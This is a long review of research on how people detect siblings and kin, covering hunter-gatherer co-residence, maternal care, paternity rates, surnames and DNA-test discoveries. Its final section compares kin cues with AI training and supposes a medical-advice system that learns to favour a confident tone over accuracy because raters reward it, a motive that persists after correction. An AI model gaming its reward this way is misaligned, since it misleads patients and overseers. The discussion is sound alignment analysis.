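If people use emotional closeness to estimate relatedness, a close friend may set off some of the same responses as a sibling, including sexual aversion. Ackerman and colleagues tested this in two studies and expected the effect to be stronger in women. They reasoned that women should lean towards treating doubtful cases as kin because inbreeding has worse consequences for women than for men.

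In the first study, 172 women and 69 men, all heterosexual students, imagined having sex with a sibling, a close friend or a stranger of the opposite sex. They rated their disgust on an eight-point scale, apparently from 0 to 7. Women averaged 6.88 for a sibling, 3.09 for a friend and 1.77 for a stranger. Men averaged 6.90, 1.73 and 1.00 respectively. The average rating for a friend was therefore about a quarter of the way from the stranger rating to the sibling rating among women, and about an eighth of the way among men.

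This is far from treating friends as brothers. Women were also more disgusted than men by the idea of sex with a stranger, though not significantly, and this accounts for over half of the gap between the sexes in reactions to a friend. Positive feelings provide stronger evidence, because the sex difference in them depended significantly on the type of relationship. Imagining sex with a friend appealed to women much less than sex with a stranger (2.52 against 4.26), while for men the two were close (4.29 against 5.04). Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that men more often befriend women in the hope of a sexual relationship.

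Their second study therefore used a task unrelated to sex. The 244 participants, each paired with a stranger, friend or relative, took what they believed was a test of professional potential. The researchers told each pair that its joint score was in the 93rd percentile, and asked each person who deserved the credit. Both sexes gave more credit to relatives than to strangers. Women gave as much credit to friends as to relatives, while men gave no more to friends than to strangers.

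The difference between how men and women treated friends was only just significant. Men were not significantly more generous to relatives than to friends (P = .14), so the claim that they draw a sharp line between the two is weakly supported. Giving credit also requires no sacrifice, which makes it a poor measure of nepotism.

Women felt closer to their friends than men did, but differences in closeness, similarity and liking did not explain why women gave their friends more credit. If felt closeness were the kinship estimate, it should have explained this. The analysis covered only the pairs of friends, about a third of the sample, so it could have missed a modest effect.

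### Could closeness be the estimate itself?

Some evidence suggests that affection between siblings responds to kinship cues. In the 2021 Finnish study, years of living together improved sibling relationships only where MPA was absent. If familiarity alone were responsible, those years would have mattered with or without MPA. But the premium account also allows the index to increase affection, as long as the index has a separate effect on help.

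Affection may even vary with the certainty of kinship. *Relatives with lower paternity uncertainty are perceived as kinder* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes an online survey by Radim Kuba and Jaroslav Flegr in which 9,128 Czech and Slovak adults rated how kind their relatives were. Among grandparents, mothers' mothers scored highest and fathers' fathers lowest, with the other two in between. This is the order one would expect if ratings fell with each link at which a man might not be the biological father. Ratings of step-relatives did not show this pattern.

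The differences between grandparents were modest, but doubtful paternity also creates only modest differences in relatedness. A simpler explanation is that families may see more of the mother's parents. The volunteers were also rating kindness, which is only loosely connected with what a grandparent gave up for them.

Romantic love is the main difficulty for the idea that emotional closeness is the mind's estimate of kinship. *Principles of Relationship Differentiation* reports two studies, of 455 young adults and 171 middle-aged couples, which found that people feel close to both kin and partners. Partners differ from kin in keeping closer track of whether favours are returned. If closeness in general were the estimate, people should lose sexual interest in their partners as they grew closer to them, as siblings are supposed to. The idea can be right only if family affection is a separate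 feeling that a rating from 1 to 10 does not distinguish from love or friendship.

### What evidence would decide between the accounts?

Adoptive siblings would help separate the closeness-only and premium accounts. Researchers could ask adults who grew up with both a biological and an adopted sibling to rate how close they feel to each sibling and to a friend, then offer them a real choice between keeping money and giving it to each person. If only closeness matters, people who feel equally close to all three should give them equal amounts. If the premium depends on the cues of a shared childhood, both siblings should receive more than the friend. If it depends on knowing who is a genetic relative, only the biological sibling should. The adopted sibling would need to have arrived as a baby, so that the participant had the same cues for both.

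Researchers would need to measure closeness with several questions instead of one, asked on two occasions, so that they could correct for random error. They should also collect the ratings before anyone needs help, then follow the families for some years and record who asked for help as well as who gave it. Without a record of requests, they couldn't distinguish a brother who never needed a loan from one whom nobody would lend to.

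Testing whether emotional closeness serves as an estimate of kinship requires changing how close people feel. Researchers could have unrelated men and women spend weeks working together and having personal conversations, then compare them with pairs who met only briefly. If closeness is the estimate, the pairs who grew closer should help each other more and also find each other less sexually attractive. If they help each other more but their attraction is unchanged or stronger, closeness can motivate help without being a sign of kinship.

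## How reliable were the cues in hunter-gatherer groups?

People could have evolved to rely on shared childhood and maternal care only if these cues were reliable in ancestral groups. A cue's reliability is the probability that someone who shows it is kin. It depends on how common kin are among the people a child knows, and on how much more often kin show the cue than other people do. Researchers cannot observe ancestral groups, so they estimate both quantities from people who live by hunting, fishing and gathering today.

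### Who lives with whom?

Hill, Walker and colleagues (2011), in *Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure*, analysed who lived together among 5,067 people in 32 foraging societies. The average person lived in a band with 28.2 adults. Both sons and daughters could stay in their parents' band or leave it. Most members of a band were genetically unrelated, and close relatives such as parents and siblings generally made up less than 10% of it.

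It is surprising that hunter-gatherers live with few of their relatives if people like to live with kin. *Sex equality can explain the unique social structure of hunter-gatherer bands* (2015) presents a computer model in which everyone tries to live with as many kin as possible. If only men choose, brothers can stay together. If wives have an equal say, a man may join his sister's camp. Her husband may already have brought his own brother, whose wife wants her parents nearby. The lead researcher, Mark Dyble, explains in Archaeology's *Hunter-Gatherer Family Groups* (2015) that everyone then has some kin in the camp, but nobody has many.

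According to The Scientist's *Gender Equality in Hunter-Gatherer Groups*, 12% of pairs in simulated camps of 20 people were unrelated when both sexes chose whom to live with, compared with 0.6% when only men did. In real camps, the figure was 11.2% among the Agta of the Philippines and 28.6% among the BaYaka of Congo, both foraging populations, and 4.2% in a farming population. These percentages apparently don't count in-laws as unrelated. *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups* (Dyble, Migliano and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 24% of adult pairs in the same Agta camps were genetic kin. In-laws, broadly defined, must therefore have made up between about half and two-thirds of the pairs.

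In the 2021 study, the researchers interviewed all the adults in 15 Agta camps about their family trees, covering 615 people. Adults had an average relatedness (r) of 0.074 to the other adults in their camp, close to the 0.080 average across 34 foraging populations. Meerkats, which rear their young cooperatively, average 0.34 within their groups. Agta children were more closely related to each other than the adults were, at 0.117, slightly less than first cousins. By Hamilton's rule, a child who helped every other child in the camp indiscriminately would gain only if the benefit was more than eight times the cost, while a child who helped a full sibling would gain if the benefit was more than twice the cost. Agta children therefore had much to gain from telling siblings apart from other campmates.

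In-laws complicate this because people also share an interest in their relatives' children. A woman isn't genetically related to her brother's wife, but the wife's children are her nieces and nephews, who are half as closely related to her as her own children would be. Dyble and colleagues estimated that an average campmate's future children would be 15% as closely related to an Agta adult as the adult's own. People can't detect this kind of tie by seeing a mother nurse a baby, because they have to know who married whom.

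### How much do years together reveal?

Agta families often move. In the 11 camps with suitable data, stability averaged 0.51 on a scale where 1 means nobody joined or left between the researchers' visits and 0 means the whole membership changed. The average adult had relatives with a relatedness (r) of at least 1/16 in about four of the 15 camps, and the average household could have joined kin of either spouse in nearly seven.

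This movement makes shared years informative. Suppose a child has 22 other children in its camp, about the Agta average, and three of them are its siblings. Without any cue, the chance that a given child is a sibling is 3 in 22, or 14%. Now assume, using rates invented for illustration, that each year a sibling has a 98% chance of remaining in the same camp as the child and any other child has an 80% chance.

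| Years together | Siblings still together | Others still together | Chance that someone still there is a sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| 1 | 98% | 80% | 16% |
| 5 | 90% | 33% | 30% |
| 10 | 82% | 11% | 55% |
| 15 | 74% | 4% | 77% |

After ten years, for instance, the child would on average still live with 3 × 0.82 = 2.5 siblings and 19 × 0.11 = 2 other children, so siblings are 55% of those who remain. One year of living together is almost no help in telling siblings from other children. In a village where nobody ever moved, the share of siblings in the last column would stay at 14% for life.

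A child could do much better by counting only those who sleep at its own hearth. If 80% of its 3 siblings and 2% of the 19 other children sleep there for ten years, the chance that a hearth companion is a sibling is 2.4 / (2.4 + 0.38), or 86%. Time spent near someone during the day is a poorer guide. Chaudhary, Page and colleagues (2024), in *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks*, used portable sensors to record who was close to Agta and BaYaka children under four. In both populations, unrelated campmates as a group were among the children's main contacts. There are many more of them than siblings, so their time adds up even if each is seldom near.

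The example also treats all non-siblings as strangers. Anthropologists report that the Agta can join a camp only if they have a kinship tie to someone in it, so related families may well move together. If they do, many of the non-sibling children who stay for ten years will be cousins, and treating a cousin as a sibling is a less serious error than treating a stranger as one.

### What does seeing one's mother nurse a baby reveal?

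Maternal perinatal association (MPA) is less reliable the more often a mother cares for other women's babies as she does her own. Suppose a girl sees her mother nurse two younger siblings, and other women in the camp have ten babies during her childhood. If her mother regularly nurses 1% of other women's babies, the chance that a baby she nurses is the girl's sibling is 2 / (2 + 0.1), or 95%. If she nurses 10% of them, the chance falls to 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%.

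How reliable maternal care is as a cue depends on which kind of care the child responds to. *Stepfamilies, adoption and other forms of the family in hunter-gatherers* (Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues, 2024) notes that mothers are the main carers, but other people can provide up to half of a child's care. A girl who took every baby her mother held for a sibling would therefore often be wrong. She would make fewer mistakes if she responded only to a newborn that her mother nursed day after day and slept beside at night. The questionnaire studies could not test which kind of care children respond to, because they did not record what care participants had seen.

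Even when MPA is correct, it leaves the father open. A shared mother contributes 1/4 to r, and a shared father would add another 1/4. If the probability that two children of one mother have the same father is p, then:

expected r = 1/4 + 1/4 × p

If two children of the same mother have a 0.5 chance of sharing a father (p = 0.5), their expected relatedness (r) is 0.375. If they have different fathers (p = 0), r is still 0.25, twice that of first cousins. Seeing one's mother care for a newborn (maternal perinatal association, or MPA) is therefore a robust cue, although a child who always assumed an r of 0.5 would sometimes help a half-sibling too much.

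### Divorce, death and adoption

Forager children seldom live with both parents until they are grown, according to Hewlett and colleagues, who collected figures from many ethnographers.

| Society | Marriages ending in divorce | Partners in a woman's lifetime | Children not living with both genetic parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ache (Paraguay) | 61% in the first year | 11.7 | 49% |
| Aka (central Africa) | 27% | 1.9 | no figure |
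| BaYaka (Congo) | no figure | 1.1 | 18–26% |
| Bofi (central Africa) | 54% | 2.2 | 19% |
| Chabu (Ethiopia) | 46% | no figure | 66% |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 24–39% | 1.6 | no figure |

The figures are not strictly comparable. The Chabu children, for instance, were all adolescents, who have had longer than younger children to lose a parent or see their parents separate. But the figures show that maternal half-siblings must be common in some of these societies. If a woman has two children with each of two husbands, only two of the six pairs of siblings share a father, so p is 1/3 and the average r among her children is 0.33.

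Remarriage does little to weaken maternal perinatal association (MPA), the cue of seeing one's mother care for a newborn, because a mother nurses her children by both husbands. Coresidence could mislead a child whose stepfather brought his own children into the household. But after a divorce, infants and toddlers usually stay with their mothers, while older children can often choose. Unrelated step-siblings would therefore tend to arrive when they were older, leaving few years to live together. Under an evolved rule based on years of coresidence, they would register as weak kin at most.

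Older children can recognise a baby as their sibling by seeing their mother nurse it, but they lose this cue if she dies in childbirth. Complications of childbirth caused 14% of deaths among adult Agta women and 9 of 102 deaths among Aka women aged 18 to 45. If the baby survives, its older siblings have to rely on growing up with it, which may not happen because an orphan may go to live with another family.

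Through adoption, children who are not siblings also grow up together. Hewlett and colleagues searched ethnographic records of 21 foraging societies and found that adoption was common in eight and an established institution in three more. Only one, the Vedda of Sri Lanka, reportedly had none. Among the Inuit, between 25% and 70% of children expect to be adopted, depending on the community. These findings are evidence against the suggestion, made by some evolutionary anthropologists, that adoption did not occur in ancestral life.

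Mistaking an adopted child for a sibling is often a small error, because adopters are often relatives. Inuit parents prefer to give a child to close kin, and Chabu adolescents in adoptive homes were usually living with a brother or their mother's brother. If an uncle's children see their adopted cousin as a sibling, they treat a relatedness of 1/8 as 1/2. Age at adoption also matters. Almost all Andaman Islander children expected to be adopted by the age of nine or ten, by which time they could have spent most of a decade with their brothers and sisters.

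### How often was the father another man?

Estimates of extra-pair paternity of up to 30%, like those that Brédart and French relied on, have not held up. UNSW's *The deep evolutionary links between monogamy and fatherhood are more complicated* (2020) puts the rate at 1–3% in the best earlier studies. Inverse, which republished the article, adds that those studies allowed researchers to set aside older estimates of 10–30%. Figures from paternity tests can mislead because men who ask for a test usually have some reason to doubt that they are the father. Later research on historical families in Belgium and South Africa, and on the Dogon, a farming people in Mali, found similarly low rates.

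A team led by the anthropologist Brooke Scelza reported that 48% of children among the Himba, cattle herders in Namibia, had a father other than their mother's husband. In 70% of couples, this was true of at least one child. The team designed a double-blind procedure with the community, and found that both men and women identified these children very accurately. The team also pointed out that nearly all earlier studies had covered people of European descent. One herding society can't show what was usual among foragers, but it does show that the rate is not negligible in every human society.

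The formula for r shows how much these rates would matter. Suppose that each child of a married woman has the same independent chance, e, of having an outside father, and that no two children share an outside father. Two of her children then have the same father only if both are her husband's, so p = (1 − e)². At a rate of 2%, p is 0.96 and the expected r is 0.49. At 48%, p is 0.27 and r is 0.32. If all the outside children had the same father, p at 48% would be 0.50 and r would be 0.375. Even at the highest reported rate, maternal siblings would be much closer kin than cousins.

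Infidelity reduces a man's relatedness far more. His expected relatedness to his wife's child is 1/2 × (1 − e), where e is the proportion of children fathered by other men, so it falls from 0.49 at a rate of 2% to 0.26 at 48%. At the lower rate, remarriage would have reduced relatedness among a woman's children much more than infidelity did. If she had two children with each of two successive husbands, the children's average relatedness would be 0.33 even without any affairs.

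### Brothers and sisters through the father

Paternal half-siblings are as closely related as maternal half-siblings (r = 1/4), but neither maternal care nor shared childhood reliably identifies them, because they have different mothers and often grow up in different households. Seeing one's father care for a newborn did not predict altruism in the questionnaire studies, and facial resemblance to a father is too weak to help much.

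Koster (2018), in *Family ties*, studied Arang Dak, a village of 279 indigenous farmers in Nicaragua where people knew about kinship through children born of affairs but lacked the cues to it. Villagers mostly acknowledge these children openly and give them the father's surname, but the children usually live with their mothers. Koster asked the adults which other villagers gave them practical support at least once a month. Households that were close kin partly through such children were less likely to help each other.

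Koster doubts that hearing about a kinship tie can motivate people as strongly as growing up with it. He also suggests that the wronged wife has no stake in her husband's other child and discourages her household from helping. The results fit either explanation. Comparing these families with those of men whose first marriage ended before the second began would help to tell them apart, since the later wife would have less cause for resentment.

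Mountain gorillas offer a comparison because, unlike in most other primates, both sexes may stay in the group they were born in, so brothers and sisters can live together as adults. *Mountain gorillas maintain strong affiliative biases for maternal siblings*, a 2022 study, covers 699 pairs of siblings and 1,235 pairs of non-siblings, drawn from nearly 40,000 hours of observation of 157 wild gorillas over 14 years. Full and maternal siblings played and groomed together more than paternal siblings, who behaved much like non-siblings. Among pairs that had lived in the same group since the younger one's first year, maternal siblings groomed each other more than six times as often as paternal siblings.

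The result is unexpected because one male usually fathers most of the young in a gorilla group, which should make paternity easier to infer than in other apes. The researchers suggest that gorillas once lived mainly in groups with a single breeding male. All the young in such a group would have been at least paternal half-siblings, so living in the same group would have been a good enough cue. The mother would still have mattered, since sharing a mother as well would have raised relatedness from 1/4 to 1/2. Groups now often contain several breeding males, so non-siblings grow up alongside paternal siblings.

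This is a reasonable conjecture, but the study could not test it, because only ten of its pairs had grown up in single-male groups and all ten were paternal half-siblings. Male and female gorillas fought less if they were siblings of any type, but this difference disappeared among pairs that had known each other from infancy. Familiarity could explain the difference without any recognition of a shared father, since much of the fighting took place when females moved into a new group and met unfamiliar males.

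### Cousins, kin terms and marriage rules

A forager's cousins may live several camps away, and those in the same camp live among unrelated children who share the same paths, food and games, so a shared childhood does not reliably distinguish them. A person looking for a spouse in another camp could easily meet a first cousin who shows none of the cues, and would depend on other people to know that they were related.

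The Agta forbid marriage between people who can call each other by a kin term. Of the 80 marriages that Dyble and colleagues examined, 78 joined people with no known common ancestor, one joined second cousins and one joined first cousins. The average r between spouses was therefore about 0.002, compared with 0.010 between any two adults in the population. This comparison exaggerates the rule's effect, because the 0.010 includes parents, children and siblings, whom people would have avoided marrying anyway. The low relatedness between spouses could also reflect a preference for marrying into a distant family, which would give a couple more camps to move to.

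Marriage rules do not always reinforce the cues. Among the Paliyan of South India, one favoured form of marriage is between an adult and a stepchild or adopted child, and one researcher found that 12% of unions were of this kind. The Westermarck hypothesis predicts little sexual desire in these marriages, at least where the adult had raised the child from infancy. The marriage figures alone can't test this prediction.

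### Are surnames a cue to kinship?

Where children take their father's surname, it can help identify paternal relatives who don't share a mother. Two paternal half-siblings who have never met may have the same surname. The children of two brothers also share a surname, but the other three kinds of first cousin, who are related through at least one woman, normally don't. Chinese law banned marriage between people with the same surname from the Tang dynasty (618–907) until the early twentieth century, and Korea banned marriage within a clan until the early 2000s.

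A name is a useful cue only if it is rare. Suppose a woman has 100,000 possible partners, five of whom are cousins with her surname. If 11% of the men, about 11,000, have that name, the chance that a man with her name is her cousin is about 1 in 2,200. If only ten unrelated men have the name, the chance is 1 in 3.

In Taiwan, about 11% of people have the surname Chen. The law has never prohibited same-surname marriage, but custom discouraged it. Nakazawa, Shinohara and Fukano (2026), in *Surname match/mismatch revisited*, compared the surnames of all married couples with what random pairing would produce. In 2018, both spouses were named Chen in 0.91% of couples, compared with an expected 1.24%, and there were fewer same-surname couples than expected for each of the ten most common surnames. In 2023 there was no consistent pattern, and the share of all couples with the same surname had risen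 from 3.29% to 4.34%. Nakazawa and colleagues suggest that the old taboo may be weakening.

The number of same-surname couples looks to have risen too fast to be explained by people no longer caring about surnames. The figures cover all existing marriages, not just new ones, and the number of same-surname couples rose by about 51,000 in five years. Taiwan registers roughly 120,000 marriages a year, so even if no older couple had died or divorced, about 8% of new couples would need to have had the same surname. That is around twice what chance would produce. A more likely explanation is that the government compiled the two sets of figures differently. The 2018 figures also show too few couples with the ten most common pairs of different surnames, such as Chen and Lin, which the taboo on same-surname marriage does not explain.

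The researchers also asked 956 students to rate the attractiveness of computer-generated faces labelled with common surnames. Sharing a surname with the face made no difference to the ratings. There was little reason to expect one, because people who share a common surname are almost never close relatives.

### Can present-day foragers stand in for ancestral groups?

Present-day foragers can tell us about ancestral life because they face some of the same practical problems. They are still modern people with long histories of their own, and Chaudhary and colleagues stress that they are "not 'living fossils'". The Agta, the Hadza and the Ache live on different continents and in different environments, yet their camps are similar in size and have similarly low relatedness. These similarities are easier to explain if mobile foraging itself tends to produce such groups.

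Dyble and colleagues describe several biases in the sample. Many foragers survive on land that farmers did not want, and all deal with farmers and states. In ten of the Agta camps, foraging took up between 19.5% and 100% of the time people spent working outside the camp. Family life can also change quickly. After the Ache moved from the forest to reservations, the share of marriages that ended within a year fell from 61% to 28%, partly because of the influence of missionaries and neighbours.

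The most serious gap is the shortage of data on settled foragers, who lived where food was plentiful and easy to defend. Their groups were larger, so relatedness within them was probably lower. Their children would also have seen the same unrelated neighbours year after year, so living in the same settlement would have been nearly useless as a cue to kinship. Coresidence could have worked only if children responded to sharing a hearth or sleeping place, which children in mobile camps could also have done.

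## What happens when cue and kinship disagree, and what do AI researchers infer?

Kinship cues mislead people in some families. An unrelated stepbrother can share a child's home for years, while a half-sibling on the father's side may live a hundred miles away. People in these families often know who is related to whom, from their parents or a DNA test. If this knowledge overrode the cues, a woman who learned that her brother was only a half-brother would come to care for him less. If only the cues mattered, she would feel no more for a full brother she had never met than for any stranger.

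### Full, half and step-siblings in patchwork families

*Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, a 2020 study by psychologists at the University of Pécs in Hungary, surveyed 196 people, mostly women, about the siblings they had known as children. Each participant could describe up to five siblings. Together they described 330, made up of 155 full siblings, 80 maternal half-siblings, 74 paternal half-siblings and 21 step-siblings. Participants had lived with 211 of these siblings and met the others weekly, monthly or only occasionally. A 27-item questionnaire measured how close each pair had been, how much they had fought, and whether either parent had favoured one of them.

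More closely related siblings generally had warmer relationships, but the difference came from siblings who had met once a month or less. Among siblings who had lived together or met at least weekly, closeness did not depend significantly on how they were related. The table shows average closeness in standard deviations above or below the sample average.

| Contact in childhood | Full siblings | Maternal half-siblings | Paternal half-siblings | Step-siblings |
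|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lived together | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.41 | −0.26 |
| Weekly | 0.20 | 0.01 | −0.23 | −0.07 |
| Monthly | −0.02 | −0.96 | 0.16 | −0.82 |
| Occasionally | 0.89 | 0.15 | −1.10 | −1.65 |

The researchers say that siblings who seldom met followed the pattern Hamilton's rule predicts. The bottom row is in that order, but its figure for full siblings apparently comes from a single report. In the monthly row, paternal half-siblings were closest, followed by full siblings and then maternal half-siblings. The two kinds of half-sibling are equally related (r = 1/4), yet they differ by 1.25 standard deviations in the bottom row. Doubtful paternity is too rare in most populations to explain a gap that large. Mothers may have encouraged their own children to get on.

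The finding for siblings who lived together is firmer, but only for full siblings and maternal half-siblings. These two groups differed by just 0.09 standard deviations, although by a rough calculation the study could have missed a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. The study provides very little evidence about step-siblings. The published breakdown of siblings who lived together lists only two, though it seems to cover 136 of the 211 reports.

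Even if there were truly no difference between full siblings and maternal half-siblings, that would not show that people ignore what they know about relatedness. Both kinds of sibling share a mother, so their cues were nearly the same, and the Hungarian study did not record which cues each person had seen. In the 2016 student samples, stated relatedness did predict altruism between siblings with the same cues. Those participants said what they would give up for a sibling as adults, while the Hungarian participants reported how they had felt as children. Knowledge of relatedness may matter more for adult sacrifice than for childhood feelings.

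*Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* summarises two other results that seem to conflict. In a large German sample, adults felt closer to full siblings than to half-siblings if they had grown up apart, but not if they had grown up together. In a polygynous Mormon community in the United States, parents expected children to treat full and paternal half-siblings alike, but those children still felt closer to their full siblings as adults, went to more of their birthdays and weddings, and gave them more childcare and money. Whether the siblings shared a mother could explain both results. German half-siblings who grow up together usually have the same mother, whereas half-siblings in a polygynous family have the same father and different mothers. If so, being told that they were all brothers and sisters did not make up for the missing cue of a shared mother.

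More closely related siblings also had more conflict. Among siblings who had lived together, full siblings scored 0.46 for conflict and maternal half-siblings −0.16. The researchers suggest that full siblings compete for the attention of the same two parents, while a half-sibling can often turn to a parent the other does not share. Participants also felt that their mothers had favoured them over paternal half-siblings and their fathers had favoured them over maternal ones, so the parents, at least, seem to have distinguished between their own children and their partner's.

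### When a DNA test reveals the facts

Children in patchwork families usually learn who is related to whom as they grow up, so they get the facts and the cues together. A DNA test can change what people know about their kinship after a relationship has lasted for decades. Guerrini, Robinson and colleagues (*Family secrets*, 2022) surveyed users of services that compare customers' DNA and list their genetic relatives. A testing company emailed about a million people in October 2020, and 23,196 gave usable answers. Their average age was 63.

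Of these, 646 had learned that someone they believed to be their biological parent was not. About half (52%) said the consequences for them had been positive, 17% said negative, and the rest said neutral or none. Forty-five per cent said that their feelings about themselves finally made sense, while 14% no longer felt like themselves. Their regret at having used the service averaged 15 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 10 among everyone who had learned something new. Only about 2% of the people emailed are in the sample, and those devastated by the result may have been less willing to answer.

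Guerrini and colleagues asked about consequences and sense of self, but not about love for the parent who turned out to be unrelated. In answers to open questions, some of the 646 respondents described damaged family relationships, especially with their mothers. The test usually shows that the mother is related to the child (r = 1/2) and the man who raised the child is not (r = 0). If affection followed relatedness, he should have lost most of it. Anger at a mother is easier to explain as a response to her keeping the secret.

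For *Discovering Misattributed Paternity After DNA Testing and its Impact on Psychological Well-Being*, Shepard, Diamond and colleagues (2022) interviewed 33 people who had learned through DNA testing that the man they thought was their biological father was not. Fifteen had been conceived with donated sperm. The main themes in both groups were grief, a search for connection and belonging, and betrayal and anger. All had volunteered through posts on sites such as Facebook and Reddit, so they were probably more affected than most. Shepard and colleagues also cite a study that compared 87 families formed through donated eggs, sperm or embryos with 54 other families. Relationships were better when parents had told the child about the donation before the age of seven. Parents who tell a child early may differ in other ways, but if the missing genetic tie caused the harm, telling a child early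 should do as much damage as telling them late.

*Direct-to-consumer genetic testing*, a study of prospective customers, reports that most thought an unexpected result would not change their family relationships, which they said rested on shared history and loyalty. They may be right that they would go on loving the same people, but they may underestimate how painful the discovery would be.

### Meeting unknown brothers and sisters

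Newly discovered siblings are the opposite case, because they are kin who never showed the cues. In the survey by Guerrini and colleagues, 1,851 people had identified a full or half-sibling through the service. Of these, 82% tried to contact the sibling, and 92% of those who tried got a reply. Among people who identified their biological father, 34% tried to contact him and 61% of those heard back, though many of the fathers were probably dead.

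People take an interest in siblings they have never lived with, so knowing about the relationship can be enough to motivate them. But answering a message takes little effort, and many of these siblings had joined a service designed to find relatives, so they were more likely than most people to welcome contact. Sciba (2025), in *Genetic Relative-Finder Services*, interviewed users who had formed important relationships with relatives they found, and others whom relatives had rejected. After the first shock, many may still have to work out how close to become, which siblings who grew up together rarely have to do.

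Some discoveries did change people's lives. One respondent in the 2020 survey moved to be near a newly found mother and half-siblings. Another took up the hobbies of a biological father, and felt more like him than like either of the parents at home. These cases are rare. Among the 14,134 who had learned anything new about themselves or their relatives, 64 moved house and 75 changed their name as a result, though many of the 14,134 had learned only about distant ancestors.

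### Why do so few fathers take a test?

A man who doubts that a child is his can now find out by having a hair tested. In *Uncertainty about paternity*, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2024) surveyed representative samples of 969 Germans and 1,002 Spaniards at home. Only 4% of fathers in each country had taken a paternity test, but 38% of childless men in Germany and 33% in Spain said they would take one if they were married with a three-year-old. Participants overestimated how often fathers are mistaken, putting the rate at about 10% in Germany and 20% in Spain, compared with 1–3% in the best genetic studies.

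Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero attribute the gap to anticipated regret. A paternity test could wreck a man's relationship with his partner and child if it showed he was not the father, and it would insult his partner even if it showed he was. A quarter of Spanish mothers and 13% of German mothers said they would disapprove of a test or threaten divorce. The gap may also reflect the difference between imagining a test and taking one.

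The result can support either view of what fathers value. A man may not bother with a test because he would go on loving the child he has raised whatever it showed, or he may avoid one because he suspects the answer would change how he feels. To separate these motives, researchers could ask fathers whether they would take a test if their partner would never find out. Those who still refused would more likely be protecting their relationship with the child.

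The consequences can be severe for men who find out that a child is not biologically theirs. Muzingili, Gozho and Robson (2025), in *Moral crime! Being a non-paternity father from DNA paternity tests*, studied 22 men in Zimbabwe and report distress, mistrust, stigma, loss of identity and isolation. Ezeaku (2026) reviewed nine studies of unexpected parentage discoveries and found that family relationships often broke down and that the news undermined men's trust in their partners and their role as fathers, especially in cultures that link fatherhood with masculinity and lineage. Most of these studies are descriptive, and few follow families for long. They also don't show whether a man withdraws from the child because it is not his or because he has separated from its mother.

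### Do people value relatives, or the people the cues picked out?

People seem to value both the cues and actual kinship, but in different ways. Sexual aversion seems to depend on the cues and little on known kinship. It seems to have arisen in Taiwan's minor marriages although the couples apparently knew they were unrelated, and some relatives who met after adoption felt attracted although they knew they were kin. Affection between siblings also seems to depend largely on growing up together, at least when they have the same mother.

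Children form these attachments before they can understand genetic descent. Shepard and colleagues describe an experiment in which children aged four to seven heard about a boy born to one man and raised by another. The children did not realise until about seven that he would look like the first man and hold the beliefs of the second. By that age, most children have spent years with their brothers and sisters, so their bond cannot depend on that understanding.

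Facts about kinship matter more for decisions that people think about, such as whether to trace a parent, answer a half-sibling's message or take a paternity test. People learn from their culture that blood ties matter, and many want to know their medical history or why they never felt they fitted in, so their interest need not come from an evolved desire to be near relatives. Natural selection also could not have prepared anyone to respond to a list of DNA matches. Still, someone who valued only familiar people would have no reason to prefer an unknown brother to an equally interesting stranger.

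Researchers could test this by asking customers who order a DNA kit how close they feel to each parent and sibling and how much they would help them, then asking again a year after the results. In the 2020 survey, about 2.8% of respondents had learned that a parent was not their biological parent, so a sample of 10,000 might include around 280 of them. The researchers could compare this group with customers who learned of a family secret that left their kinship unchanged, such as a parent's earlier marriage. If closeness to the father fell only in the first group, the cause would probably be the genetic fact, whereas a fall in closeness to the mother in both groups would probably be due to the secrecy.

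### Kin cues and the training of AI systems

The brain cannot detect genetic relatedness directly, so it evolved to rely on cues that usually accompany kinship. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, face a similar problem. Developers reward a system for its behaviour, and the system may learn to pursue something that only coincided with the intended goal during training.

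In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner argues that the genome cannot locate the concept of death in a child's brain, because the child learns that concept and it probably won't form in a predictable place. He compares this to the difficulty an engineer would have in finding a trained neural network's learned concept of a tree by scanning the network. Turner infers that genes cannot directly make people afraid of death by specifying a circuit that detects thoughts of it, and that they cannot hardcode many other values and biases either. His summary uses the fear of death as its example, not kinship. He relates the argument to a post by Steven Byrnes, who calls social instincts "tricky" because of the symbol grounding problem, which is how something inside a mind comes to refer to something outside it.

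"Brother" is a learned concept too, so Turner's argument would help explain why evolution relied on cues. Years of sleeping near the same person might be simple enough for an inborn circuit to detect. Maternal perinatal association (MPA) is harder to explain, because recognising one's mother nursing a newborn seems to require several learned concepts. Either genes can attach motives to more complex situations than Turner allows, or children respond to something simpler, such as a baby's cry or smell close to their mother. We cannot tell which from the sibling studies.

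One reader objected that Turner's wording was too strong, because what one person calls a roundabout method another might call direct specification. Much of the disagreement over kin cues may be about words. A circuit that increases a child's affection for anyone who lives with them for ten years is a roundabout way of making children love their siblings, but it works because of the genes.

*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to criticise shard theory, Turner and Quintin Pope's account of how people come to value things. But heritable differences in values would not refute Turner's argument. If some people inherited a stronger response to years of living together, their aversion to incest would be partly heritable even though their genes contained no concept of a sister. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* estimates that innate reward circuitry might take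 thousands of lines of code to describe, while an adult's desires would take millions or billions. A rule about who shares one's home could fit within thousands of lines.

Many warnings about AI that draw on evolution use the example of contraception, which lets people have sex without having the children for which natural selection favoured it. Kin cues suggest a further worry, that a motive can persist after a person learns that the cue was wrong. Suppose a developer rewards a system for medical answers that doctors rate highly, and both accurate answers and confident-sounding ones tend to get high ratings. If training makes the system favour a confident tone, telling it that a confident answer isn't necessarily accurate may change nothing, just as knowing that they were unrelated did not help couples in minor marriages.

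The same persistence can look reassuring. A father who keeps loving a child after a DNA test shows they are unrelated is making a mistake by the standard of inclusive fitness, but few people would want him to stop. If training gave an AI system a good motive, developers would want that motive to survive new information too. The cues also worked well for most people in the conditions where they evolved, so a motive based on a correlate need not fail often.

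AI training also differs from evolution in how quickly someone can find and correct a mistake. Natural selection acted only through how many descendants people left, over many generations. A developer can write questions to which the accurate answer sounds hesitant, see which answers the system chooses, and retrain it before anyone uses it. This works only if the developer has an independent way to measure the intended goal. A DNA test can check kinship, but checking medical advice may depend on the judgement of other doctors, who may also be swayed by a confident tone.
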